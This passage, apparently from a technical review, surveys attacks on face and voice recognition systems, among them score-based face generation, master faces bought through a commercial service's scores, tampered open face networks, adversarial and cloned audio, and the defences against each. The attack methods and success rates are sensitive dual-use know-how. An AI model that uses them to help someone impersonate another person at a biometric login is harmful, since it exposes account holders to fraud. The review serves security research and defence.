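| Unknown network, imperfect face generator | 0.33 |
| Known network, imperfect face generator | 0.46 |
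| Known network, perfect face generator | 0.53 |
| Known network, perfect face generator, top 100 directions | 0.64 |

Only about 0.2% of faces passed in the first row. The improved attack works because it reduces the mismatch between the networks, the generator's errors and the part of the template that the chosen directions miss.

### Faces that match many people

Many systems tell the user only whether they have been accepted. An impostor who gets no scores can still do better than chance by using master faces, which match unusually many people. Paik and Hwang explain that early master faces attracted attention, but follow-up studies found that they did no better than random faces against an unknown modern system. The trial-and-error methods used to find them often settled for poor solutions, and the faces depended heavily on the network used in the search.

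Paik and Hwang revived the idea by choosing a set of faces that together match as many people as possible. Suppose one face matches Anna, Ben and Carl, another matches Ben, Carl and Dina, and a third matches only Eva and Finn. An attacker with two attempts could match four people by using the two faces with the most matches, but five by using the first and third.

This requires knowing how the target system arranges faces. Many companies build their systems on a commercial service that anyone can buy, and they often disclose which one. The attacker can therefore pay the service to compare faces from public collections and use the scores to work out the arrangement, without contacting the target system. For Amazon's service, this cost about $100. The table shows how often at least one of the attacker's faces matched an enrolled person on the web photographs.

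| System | False match rate | Attempts | Random faces | Chosen faces | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElasticFace (open) | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 times |
| ElasticFace (open) | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 times |
| ElasticFace (open) | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.2 times |
| ElasticFace (open) | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 3.09% | 12.13% | 3.9 times |
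| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 times |
| Amazon | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 times |
| Amazon | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.92% | 5.22% | 1.8 times |

The largest gain, 9.5 times, is the least certain and came with the smallest success rate, less than one in 1,000. In a second collection of 10,572 people, the same setting gave a gain of 4 times, from about one person matched to about four. Paik and Hwang also reported results for the settings that worked best, which a real attacker couldn't identify in advance. The gains at one in 10,000 are more reliable because they are based on more matches.

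Small false-match rates matter more when many people are enrolled. If an office door used Amazon's service at a false-match rate of one in 10,000 and had 100 enrolled employees, an intruder trying 30 random faces would have about a 25% chance of opening it. With 30 chosen faces, the chance would be about 56%. Both figures assume that matches with different people are independent. The intruder could not choose which employee to impersonate.

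Master faces made on the attacker's own network, without paying for any comparisons, also worked to some extent on Amazon's service. With 30 attempts at a false match rate of one in 10,000, they matched 0.468% of people, more than random faces did but fewer than faces tailored to the service. With five attempts, they did no better than random faces.

### A few facial features or a compact embedding

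Each direction in the embedding combines many numbers, and Parde and colleagues found that each number mixes identity, sex and viewpoint. A hundred directions are therefore not a short list of facial features. The attacks also generate whole faces instead of changing only the lips or eyebrows, so they can't show whether the critical facial features are decisive.

A match does not seem to require an obvious visible resemblance. Kim and colleagues note that their generated faces look unlike the victims, although some scored higher than a second photograph of the real person. The master faces for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnicities. Paik and Hwang attribute the look of these master faces to the photographs used by the method, in which white men are probably over-represented.

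Still, nobody rated the lips, eyes or eyebrows in these faces, so the faces may share some critical features with their victims. A direct test would change only those features in a generated face that passes, then measure how much its similarity to the victim falls.

The role of the embedding's geometry has better evidence. Kim and colleagues repeated their attack on networks with the same basic design as TopoFR but different training. The attack's success fell from 89.3% to 41.3% on a network trained with a method that spreads people more evenly over the embedding. It fell to 0.13% on a network trained with a method intended to keep accuracy high at strict thresholds, which Kim and colleagues suggest also makes the network's geometry less like that of open networks. The attacker used the same network throughout, so someone who trained a network to resemble the new target might do better.

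Identity also occupies so little of the embedding that an attacker can make a network confuse two chosen people and hardly affect how it recognizes anyone else. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) modified only the last layer of a network with 512-number embeddings, using a linear transformation and no further training. The network then accepted photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time, while its accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05%. The attacker has to alter the model before anyone installs it, for example by publishing a modified copy of a popular open network. Once the altered model is installed, the impostor needs no disguise or altered image.

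These results show that networks arrange people in a similar and fairly compact way. The networks may all depend on the same few facial features, but they would also arrange people similarly if they shared many features. The attacks therefore fit the few-features explanation but give it little independent support.

### Withholding scores and limiting attempts

The attacks described so far depend on conditions that an operator can often remove, such as access to scores, repeated attempts or the ability to upload a file. Defenders of deployed systems can therefore argue that a weakness in the network matters only if the rest of the system lets an impostor exploit it.

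Withholding scores has the clearest benefit. The attack of Kim and colleagues, which succeeded over 90% of the time, needs scores to locate the template. Without them, an outsider is left with methods like that of Paik and Hwang, which succeeded about 1% of the time against Amazon's service with 30 attempts at a false match rate of one in 10,000. The two papers set their thresholds differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is very large.

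Kim and colleagues note that hiding scores from users doesn't hide them from insiders, such as developers who can read the service's raw responses. The work on master faces also shows that a building's door may display only "accepted" or "rejected" while the company behind its software sells scores to anyone. Paik and Hwang suggest adding random noise to those scores. They didn't test this, but their attack worked less well on Amazon's service, where they had to estimate similarities from the published scores.

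Limits on attempts help against both attacks. At Amazon's threshold of 99, the success rate of the score-based attack stayed low until about 50 queries, then rose sharply. At thresholds of 80 and 90, the attack almost always succeeded with about 60 queries. Older score-based attacks usually need thousands of queries. With only 100, the three that Kim and colleagues examined succeeded about 1% of the time, even at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

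Limiting the attempts on each account is less effective against an attacker who will accept any victim. With five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts that use Amazon's service at a false match rate of one in 10,000, random faces would open about 0.5 accounts on average and chosen faces about 1.4. To detect this, an operator would have to notice the pattern across accounts. Earlier score-based attacks adapted each query to the last answer, which left recognisable traces. The new attack avoids those traces by using a fixed set of images, although an operator might still notice the same images recurring.

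### Checks by several models

A system can accept a face only if two different networks both accept it. Li and colleagues tested 10,000 altered photographs that VGG Face misidentified as a chosen victim. AlexNet, an older design that they had retrained on the same people, identified none of them as the intended victim. It still misclassified most of them, so the alterations worked on AlexNet for evading recognition but not for impersonation.

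This is strong evidence that the safeguard works against faint alterations designed for one network. It is weaker evidence that it works against images prepared to fool both networks, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Unlike faint noise, a generated face imitates a position that many networks represent in similar ways, so one face could pass several checks. Kim and colleagues didn't test their faces against two systems at once.

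The choice of a second model therefore matters. If two networks made independent errors and each accepted one false face in 1,000, together they would accept one in a million. Networks with nearly the same geometry would accept far more. The network that cut the score-based attack's success to 0.13% would probably make a better second check than another standard one. Adding a second check also rejects more genuine users, up to 2% if each network wrongly rejects 1%.

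A system can also ask for several views of the face, which Li and colleagues recommend because a single alteration rarely worked on two or three photographs of the attacker. This should help most against glasses or make-up, since an attacker who can feed in digital images may be able to calculate a new alteration for each view.

### Masks and injected images

Systems that use a camera can also check whether a live person is in front of it. Presentation attack detection looks for signs of a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Injection detection looks for images that reached the software without coming from the camera. Either check could stop an image that matches the victim perfectly, because neither depends on whose face it shows.

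Neither 2026 paper tests this safeguard, since the researchers submitted digital images directly. Kim and colleagues report that all their generated faces passed Amazon's face detector, but the detector only checks whether an image contains a face. They acknowledge that printing could distort the faces and that sensors might detect the deception, but argue that an attacker could combine their method with existing spoofing techniques. The 92.8% success rate therefore applies to a service that accepts uploaded images, and the rate at a supervised camera could be much lower.

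Software can also search an image for signs of alteration. Ordinary noise filters seem little use. Li and colleagues applied three standard filters to 100 altered photographs, and every photograph still passed as the victim.

Training a separate detector on examples of attacks is more promising, but the detector's success depends on which attacks it has learned. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that the most popular defence, adversarial training of the face network itself, protects the network against specific attacks but leaves it vulnerable to others. Some systems instead try to remove the alteration before comparing faces. Cleaning every image can make the system reject more genuine users, so one approach cleans only the images that a detector flags as suspicious. If the detector misses an attack, the system compares the altered image without cleaning it. A generated face may also lack the noise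 that such detectors look for, because it is a new picture and not an altered photograph.

### Human review

A careful reviewer who compares the submitted face with the victim's photograph should catch many impostors that the network accepts, because people and networks make different mistakes in these cases. The generated faces often don't look like the victims, and some master faces don't even appear to be of the same sex. The faintly altered photographs that Rozsa and colleagues made still look like the attacker. None of the attack papers measured how many impostors a reviewer would catch.

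Reviewers differ greatly in ability, however. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgements with those of six face systems. The systems' judgements were closest to those of the people who scored highest. David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, said an average reviewer "may not be better than a specific model". He recommends measuring reviewers' ability as one would a model's. The study used no deliberately deceptive faces, and agreeing with an algorithm on ordinary faces doesn't show that a reviewer can catch its errors.

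Reviewers may also trust a match when they have good reason to doubt it. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face misidentification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. These cases involved mistaken matches rather than attacks, but they show that human review doesn't guarantee that a false match will be caught.

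Many face recognition systems make routine decisions without human review. NIST gives aircraft boarding and access control as examples of automated uses in which false matches must be rare and people seldom need to intervene. Such a system might accept a generated face that looks nothing like the victim without anyone seeing it.

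## Impersonation of speaker recognition and the safeguards against it

Like a face system, a voice login accepts a person if the new embedding is close enough to the stored template. An impostor can try to achieve this by imitating the victim's voice unaided, adding faint, calculated noise to someone else's recording, or using a computer-generated copy of the victim's voice. Only imitation depends on the network relying on a few features that a person can change at will, and it seems to be the least effective of the three.

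### From a recording to an embedding

Most voice networks process frequency measurements rather than the sound wave itself. The system first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a version of ECAPA-TDNN that takes 25-millisecond frames, starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, and makes 80 measurements per frame. Four seconds of speech become about 400 frames, or 32,000 numbers.

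The network's layers combine each frame with its neighbours and compute internal features for it. A longer recording still has more numbers than a shorter one at this point, so the network pools the features over time. For each feature it calculates a weighted mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

μ = Σ αₜhₜ

σ = √(Σ αₜhₜ² − μ²)

Here hₜ is the strength of the feature in frame t. The weights αₜ add up to 1 and let some frames count more than others. Suppose a feature has strengths 1, 3, 2 and 2 in four equally weighted frames. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, whatever order the frames come in. Pooling therefore keeps how strong and how variable a feature was, but not when it occurred. A final layer reduces the pooled values to the embedding, which in ECAPA-TDNN often has 192 numbers.

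Every recording gets an embedding of the same length, however little speech it contains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in their August 2026 review, *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, that an embedding of a few seconds of speech depends heavily on which sounds the speaker happened to make.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of voice systems as an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On a standard test made from online videos, ECAPA-TDNN has an equal error rate of 0.87%, and a newer system that adds a large pretrained speech model reaches 0.39%. These are good results, but the threshold is lenient, since at a rate of 0.87% the system accepts about one stranger in 115.

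### What the embedding contains

A probe is a small classifier trained on an embedding to find out what information it contains. In *Explaining Speaker and Spoof Embeddings via Probing*, Liu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of studio recordings. The probes were more than 90% accurate at identifying the sex of speakers they had not been trained on. Of the acoustic properties, they predicted average pitch best and speaking rate moderately well. They did poorly on age and accent, but the speakers varied little in either, since all were between 18 and 38 and most were native English speakers.

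Embeddings also contain information unrelated to the speaker. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, tested three older kinds of embedding and found that each could be used to identify which of six handsets had made a recording, with accuracy well above the 17% expected from guessing. Engineers had earlier tried to prevent this with joint factor analysis, which Yang and colleagues describe as modelling the speaker and the recording channel separately. The part meant for the channel also contained information about the speaker, and the next generation of systems gave up the separation.

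A probe shows that a property can be read from an embedding, but not how much it affects the distances between embeddings. Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Interpreting Hierarchical Organisation of Speaker Embeddings*, examined those distances directly by taking one network's embeddings of 40 speakers and repeatedly merging the two closest groups into a tree of clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched known labels, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores were 0.98 for speaker identity, 1.00 for sex and 0.77 for nationality.

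Near the top of the tree, the recordings split almost perfectly into women and men, although nobody had trained the network to tell them apart. Some smaller clusters matched a nationality well, such as one for Indian men, but others matched poorly. In the cluster that best matched Norwegian women, 61% of the recordings came from other people, many of them British women. The 40 speakers fell into 13 combinations of sex and nationality, or about three people in each, so a cluster that looks like a nationality may only reflect a few similar voices.

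Another group built a network whose evidence is easier to inspect. The network of Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, averages the frames of each speech sound before pooling, so that it can compare one speaker's "uh" with another's. For each of the sounds they tested, they calculated

ratio = similarity within one speaker / similarity between speakers

A ratio above 1 means that the sound helps to tell people apart. Every sound passed, though some were more useful than others.

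The frames with no recognisable speech sound also had a surprisingly high ratio. Ma and colleagues suggest that laughter, breathing and coughing reveal the speaker. These frames can also contain background noise, so the microphone or the room may explain part of the effect.

The sound-by-sound comparison missed some of what the network used. On the standard test, the equal error rate was 1.6% with whole embeddings, but 6.8% when Ma and colleagues simply averaged the similarities of the separate sounds.

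### Does any small set of voice features decide identity?

These studies show what an embedding contains, but not which features are decisive for recognizing a speaker. None of them replaced a few features of a voice, as Abudarham and Yovel did with faces. The clear split between women and men doesn't show that sex is decisive either, because a feature can separate women's voices from men's without helping to tell one woman from another.

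The experiment is also harder to do with a voice. A photo editor can change the lips without changing the eyes, but when a speaker raises their pitch, their syllable length, loudness and vowel resonances may also change, according to studies that Yang and colleagues review. Speech software could in principle shift one property at a time. Researchers could then measure how far each change moves the embedding and compare that with the distance to another speaker's embedding.

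The closest result comes from an attack on speech recognition. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, altered recordings so that a transcription program would output a chosen phrase, then checked whether two speaker networks still recognised the speaker. They set the threshold for a match so that one in 1,000 different-speaker pairs would be accepted. When the chosen phrase was "yes" or "open the door", both networks matched every altered recording to its speaker. When it was a very long phrase full of consonant clusters, ECAPA-TDNN matched only 44% of the altered recordings and the other network matched 72%.

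Phrases rich in hissing sounds such as "sh" and "s" disturbed the embedding more than phrases rich in vowels. This might mean that identity depends more on some sounds than on others. But the longest phrases also came with some of the strongest noise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of sound from the effect of the size of the alteration. The experiment also concerns evasion, not impersonation.

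The limited evidence therefore suggests that identity is spread over many features of a voice. Every speech sound contributes something, and no experiment described here has shown that a voice has a short list of critical features, as a face does.

### Is a voice a unique imprint?

The word "voiceprint" suggests a fixed mark that belongs to one person, rather than just a list of useful features. Yang and colleagues argue that no such mark is known to exist. They trace the popular use of the idea to Lawrence Kersta, who in 1962 promoted comparing spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy over time and frequency. Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications, using isolated words and a closed list of speakers.

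Later tests were less impressive. A study at Michigan State University included 34,996 comparisons. When examiners had to give an answer under conditions meant to resemble casework, they wrongly matched different people about 6% of the time and wrongly attributed recordings of one person to different people about 13% of the time. FBI examiners later reported false matches in 0.31% of 2,000 comparisons, but they reached a decision in only 34.8% of them.

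High similarity between voiceprints is evidence about who spoke, but not proof. A person's voice changes with mood, tiredness, illness, age, audience and the words spoken, so each speaker produces a range of patterns that can overlap with another speaker's. An embedding adds further variation because it depends on the network's design, its training data and the recording conditions.

Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio:

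LR = P(evidence | same speaker) / P(evidence | different speakers)

Suppose a similarity score of about 0.7 occurs in 20% of pairs from the same speaker and 0.1% of pairs from different speakers, making it 200 times as common in same-speaker pairs. If the police have 10,000 equally likely suspects, a suspect who matches at this level has only a 2% chance of being the speaker. At a voice login where 999 callers in 1,000 are genuine, the same score leaves almost no doubt that the caller is genuine, at least as long as impostors aren't trying to sound like the user. The word "voiceprint" obscures how much the meaning of a score depends on the setting.

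There is strong evidence that a person's voice varies. Speaker networks make many more errors when someone shouts after enrolling in a normal voice, or when the two recordings differ in speaking style. But variation alone does not disprove that each voice is unique. A face also looks different from every angle, and two people's vocal ranges might still never quite coincide. Yang and colleagues say only that current evidence does not support a unique voiceprint, which leaves the question open.

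A voice login can work without voices being unique, as long as the scores of genuine users and impostors are far enough apart at the chosen threshold. The low error rates on standard tests show that this is possible under matched conditions. The argument is a stronger objection to using those error rates in other conditions, such as on a bad telephone line or years after enrolment.

Their last point is that software can now reproduce a voice, so even a unique voice would not prove who was speaking.

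According to a 2024 guide for forensic speaker recognition in the United States, the wider field has rejected and discredited belief in the validity of voiceprint identification. Yet a US federal statute still lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data, and Japan's police research institute describes identification by voiceprint as a current method.

### Human mimicry

An imitator changes the features that listeners notice, such as pitch, accent, rhythm and favourite phrases. If a speaker recognition network relied on a few of these, it should often accept a good imitator. In one test, mimicry raised the false acceptance rate, the share of impostor attempts accepted, only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

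The test used a lenient threshold. Even without mimicry, the system accepted one stranger in 11, which is too many for a bank. The test doesn't show how much mimicry would help at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000. A small absolute increase there could still be a large relative one, as it was with master faces.

The result is still evidence against the idea that a handful of audible features decides identity, but it can't rule that out, because an imitator may copy the wrong features or be unable to copy the right ones. Yang and colleagues note that anatomy and long habit limit which parts of a voice people can change, and that untrained speakers make only modest acoustic changes when they impersonate someone.

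Disguise is easier than impersonation. A speaker who whispers or shouts can make a network fail to recognise them without sounding like anyone else in particular. The same was true of faces. Swapping in another person's eyes often stopped the network from recognising the original person, but rarely made it identify the face as the donor's.

### Small computed alterations

Calculated changes to a recording work much better than a human imitator, at least when the network receives the recording as a file. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of one speaker so that a network would accept them as coming from another speaker they had chosen. They used 5,669 speakers and four networks, and kept the added noise too faint to notice.

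They also played the altered recordings through three loudspeakers and re-recorded them with three mobile devices. The table shows how often the system accepted the wrong speaker, and its loudspeaker results are averages over the nine combinations of equipment. In the transfer attacks, the researchers prepared each alteration on three of the networks and tried it on the fourth.

| Target network | Known network, digital | Known network, loudspeaker | Transfer, digital | Transfer, loudspeaker |
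| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| x-vector | 100% | 100% | 88.2% | 75.8% |

Playing the altered audio through a loudspeaker stopped most white-box attacks on RawNet but none on the other three systems. RawNet learns its own features from the raw sound wave, while the others start from measurements modelled on human hearing. Wang and colleagues think those measurements survive playback better, as do the alterations built on them. When they accounted for the effects of playback while calculating the alteration, the attack success rate against RawNet rose from 33.5% to 66.9%.

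These figures seem to contradict *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that computed alterations often fail when played aloud. The setting may explain the difference, since these figures were measured with the loudspeaker 30 centimetres from the microphone in a soundproof studio, which is close to ideal for the attacker. Street noise, an echoing room or a telephone line could remove much more of the alteration.

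This attack probably doesn't depend on the network relying on a few recognisable features. The altered recording still sounds like the original speaker, so pitch, accent and rhythm are largely intact, and the noise can spread over the whole recording. Both would be expected if the attack worked on many faint or overlapping features. In the transfer tests, alterations prepared on a single other network succeeded between 11.2% and 78.2% of the time, depending on the pair, which suggests that different networks share some of these features but far from all of them.

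### Cloned speech

A voice clone is new speech that a computer generates in another person's voice. Recent systems need only a short sample of that voice, and the impostor does not need to know anything about the speaker recognition network.

People find good voice clones hard to recognise. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They identified a recording as computer-generated only about 60% of the time. In three other studies, listeners could tell real from generated speech in 72% or 73% of cases.

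Kamel and colleagues conclude that clones routinely fool speaker networks without access to the model, and that they are a more mature threat to these networks than computed alterations. The studies behind this conclusion used different data, networks and measures, so there is no single success rate to compare with the table above.

Kamel and colleagues also cite several frauds as signs that voice authentication is unsafe. In 2019, criminals who imitated a German executive's voice persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In 2024, an employee in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million after a video conference with an imitation of the company's finance chief. These frauds deceived people rather than a network, so they don't measure how often a cloned voice passes a voice login.

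A good clone copies the whole voice, so it would work even if the network didn't rely on a few features. A network that used every feature of a voice would still accept a perfect copy, while one that used only a few would also accept a poor copy. The number of features therefore affects how good the clone has to be. Testing a network with clones that each have one property deliberately wrong would show which errors it fails to detect. This would also provide the missing experiment on which voice features are decisive.

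### Generated speech without a recording of the victim

Cloning a voice normally requires a sample of it. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) showed that an attacker can use similarity scores instead, as in attacks on face recognition. The attacker knows that a certain person has enrolled, but has no recording of them and doesn't know the target network's design or weights. The attacker can submit audio under that person's name and see the score for its similarity to the template.

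The researchers tested five openly available networks at two thresholds, a lenient one at the equal error rate and a stricter one. The first two rows of the table show averages over 100 victims for attacks that adapt each submission to the previous scores. In the last row, the attacker makes a fixed set of 50 comparisons and then submits a single recording. The ranges in that row cover the five networks.

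| Attack | Comparisons, lenient | Success, lenient | Comparisons, strict | Success, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search over raw sound | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 | 100% |
| New method, adaptive | 300 | 100% | 800 | 100% |
| New method, one attempt | 50 | 62.2% to 91.7% | 50 | 17.0% to 59.8% |

The stricter threshold helped a good deal against the single attempt but not against the adaptive attack. Results were similar for two Chinese speech networks, where the single attempt succeeded 71% and 88% of the time at the lenient threshold and 4% and 17% at the strict one.

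This result is about as informative as the corresponding result for faces on whether networks rely on few features, because the part of the template that the attacker matches need not correspond to a few audible properties.

Hwang and colleagues did not test a commercial service or a system that checks for a live speaker, but they note that an app which shows the user only "accepted" or "rejected" may still receive the score from the server, and an attacker could then read it. Keeping the score on the server and limiting the number of attempts would make this attack much harder. Neither measure would stop someone who has a good voice clone, because a clone can work on the first attempt.

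### Cleaning the recording

A system can try to remove a computed alteration before it compares voices. Bai and colleagues' method hides a tenth of the recording's spectrogram, adds noise to it and rebuilds it with a generative model guided by a transcript. The model was trained only on ordinary speech, so it tends to restore the speech but not the alteration.

On 1,000 altered recordings, an unprotected ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 73.2%. A rate above 50% means that altered impostors typically scored higher than real users. Cleaning reduced the rate to 18.0%. At the equal-error threshold, the system still accepts nearly one altered recording in five and rejects nearly one genuine user in five.

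Cleaning also makes recognition of ordinary speech less accurate. Without any attack, it raised the equal error rate from 1.4% to 4.0%. Hiding more of the spectrogram raised this rate further, to 40.6% when three-quarters was hidden.

The rebuilt recording can instead be used to detect alterations. If cleaning changes the similarity score a lot, the original was probably altered. This method detected 96.9% of the altered recordings while wrongly flagging 5% of the ordinary ones. A system could then leave unflagged recordings as they are, so most genuine users would avoid the damage caused by cleaning.

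The rebuilding step, which removes the added noise, is slow. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the protection in one such method came from adding the noise rather than removing it. They therefore trained a network to add noise that disturbs the attacker's alteration more than the voice. The network processes a ten-second recording in about 0.14 seconds. They also tested it against attackers who know about the defence.

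None of this helps against clones or mimicry, because those recordings contain no faint alteration to remove.

### Detecting alterations after playback

Wang and colleagues built a detector for altered recordings, most of which had passed through a loudspeaker. It learns only from genuine speech and flags whatever looks unusual, so it doesn't need examples of every attack. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method based on cleaning.

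The figure is less reassuring when attacks are rare. If one login in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with this error rate would raise about 126 false alarms for every attack it caught. A bank could respond to such an alarm by asking for a second proof of identity, but it could hardly justify rejecting the caller.

The detector also shows that a safeguard can learn the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues first trained it on audiobooks, which are quiet and evenly read. It wrongly flagged 8.0% of other genuine audiobook recordings and 65.7% of genuine recordings from online videos, apparently because it had learned to treat background noise and unfamiliar equipment as signs of an attack. They then trained it to treat the two kinds of genuine speech alike and to keep more of the detail in each recording, which reduced the false alarms to 2.6% and 19.9%, respectively. The remaining gap suggests that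 a third kind of recording, such as one made over a poor mobile connection, could cause more false alarms.

### Spoof detectors and the length of silences

The main technical safeguard against voice clones is a spoof detector, a separate network that judges whether speech is real or computer-generated, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. Researchers found in 2021 that such detectors relied on the length of the silences in a recording. That length helped to predict whether a recording was genuine in the data used to train and test the detectors, so a detector could score well without learning much about how generated speech sounds.

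This is a clear case of shortcut learning in which the safeguard itself relied on a simple feature. It would classify a cloned voice with ordinary pauses as genuine and a real caller whose phone cut off the silence as fake.

Probing can reveal possible shortcuts of this kind. Liu and colleagues probed ECAPA-TDNN and a widely used spoof detector. The detector had discarded most information about who was speaking but kept some about sex, pitch, speaking rate and the length of the recording. Its scores were about the same for men and women, so it did not seem to use sex as a shortcut. Large changes in playback speed made it much less accurate, which may mean that it uses speaking rate or length, but changing the speed also changes the pitch and other properties.

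Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 data set that marks where each speech sound begins and ends, which makes it easier to check whether a detector relies on the speech or on the gaps. The most informative sounds differed from one speech generator to another. In a second 2026 study, the evidence that a detector used also varied with the speaker and the neighbouring sounds.

These findings suggest that generated speech has no single, lasting sign. A detector may learn patterns specific to the generators in its training data and miss speech from newer ones. In a small trial, Hwang and colleagues found that a detector flagged their generated speech less often than speech from an older public generator. They tested only one configuration and still regard detection as one of the strongest defences.

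A detector may do better if it tests whether a recording is a fake of a particular person. Yang and colleagues recommend this approach because the differences between real and cloned speech vary from speaker to speaker. A bank has genuine recordings of its customers and could make that comparison, but it would need enough recent speech from each of them.

### Voice login in practice

Outsiders can seldom measure how well commercial voice logins resist these attacks. Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic tests of their speaker verification services. The researchers asked for permission and did not get it. By contrast, researchers could test Amazon's face service, and those tests exposed its weaknesses. The attack success rates for voices therefore come from research models, and a commercial system with several safeguards could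 resist the attacks better or worse than those models do.

A bank that keeps voice login has to plan for an impostor with a good voice clone, because keeping scores secret and cleaning recordings would not stop one. The bank can add a live check, in which the caller has to repeat an unexpected phrase. This defeats a recording made in advance, but a generator that can speak any text in the victim's voice may also pass.

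Kamel and colleagues describe voice as one component of multi-factor authentication, which combines several proofs of identity. An impostor with a cloned voice then passes the voice check but still needs a code from the customer's phone or a confirmation in the bank's app. The voice check can still help catch careless impostors, and a poor match can be a reason to ask for more proof, but a good match alone should not be enough to release money.
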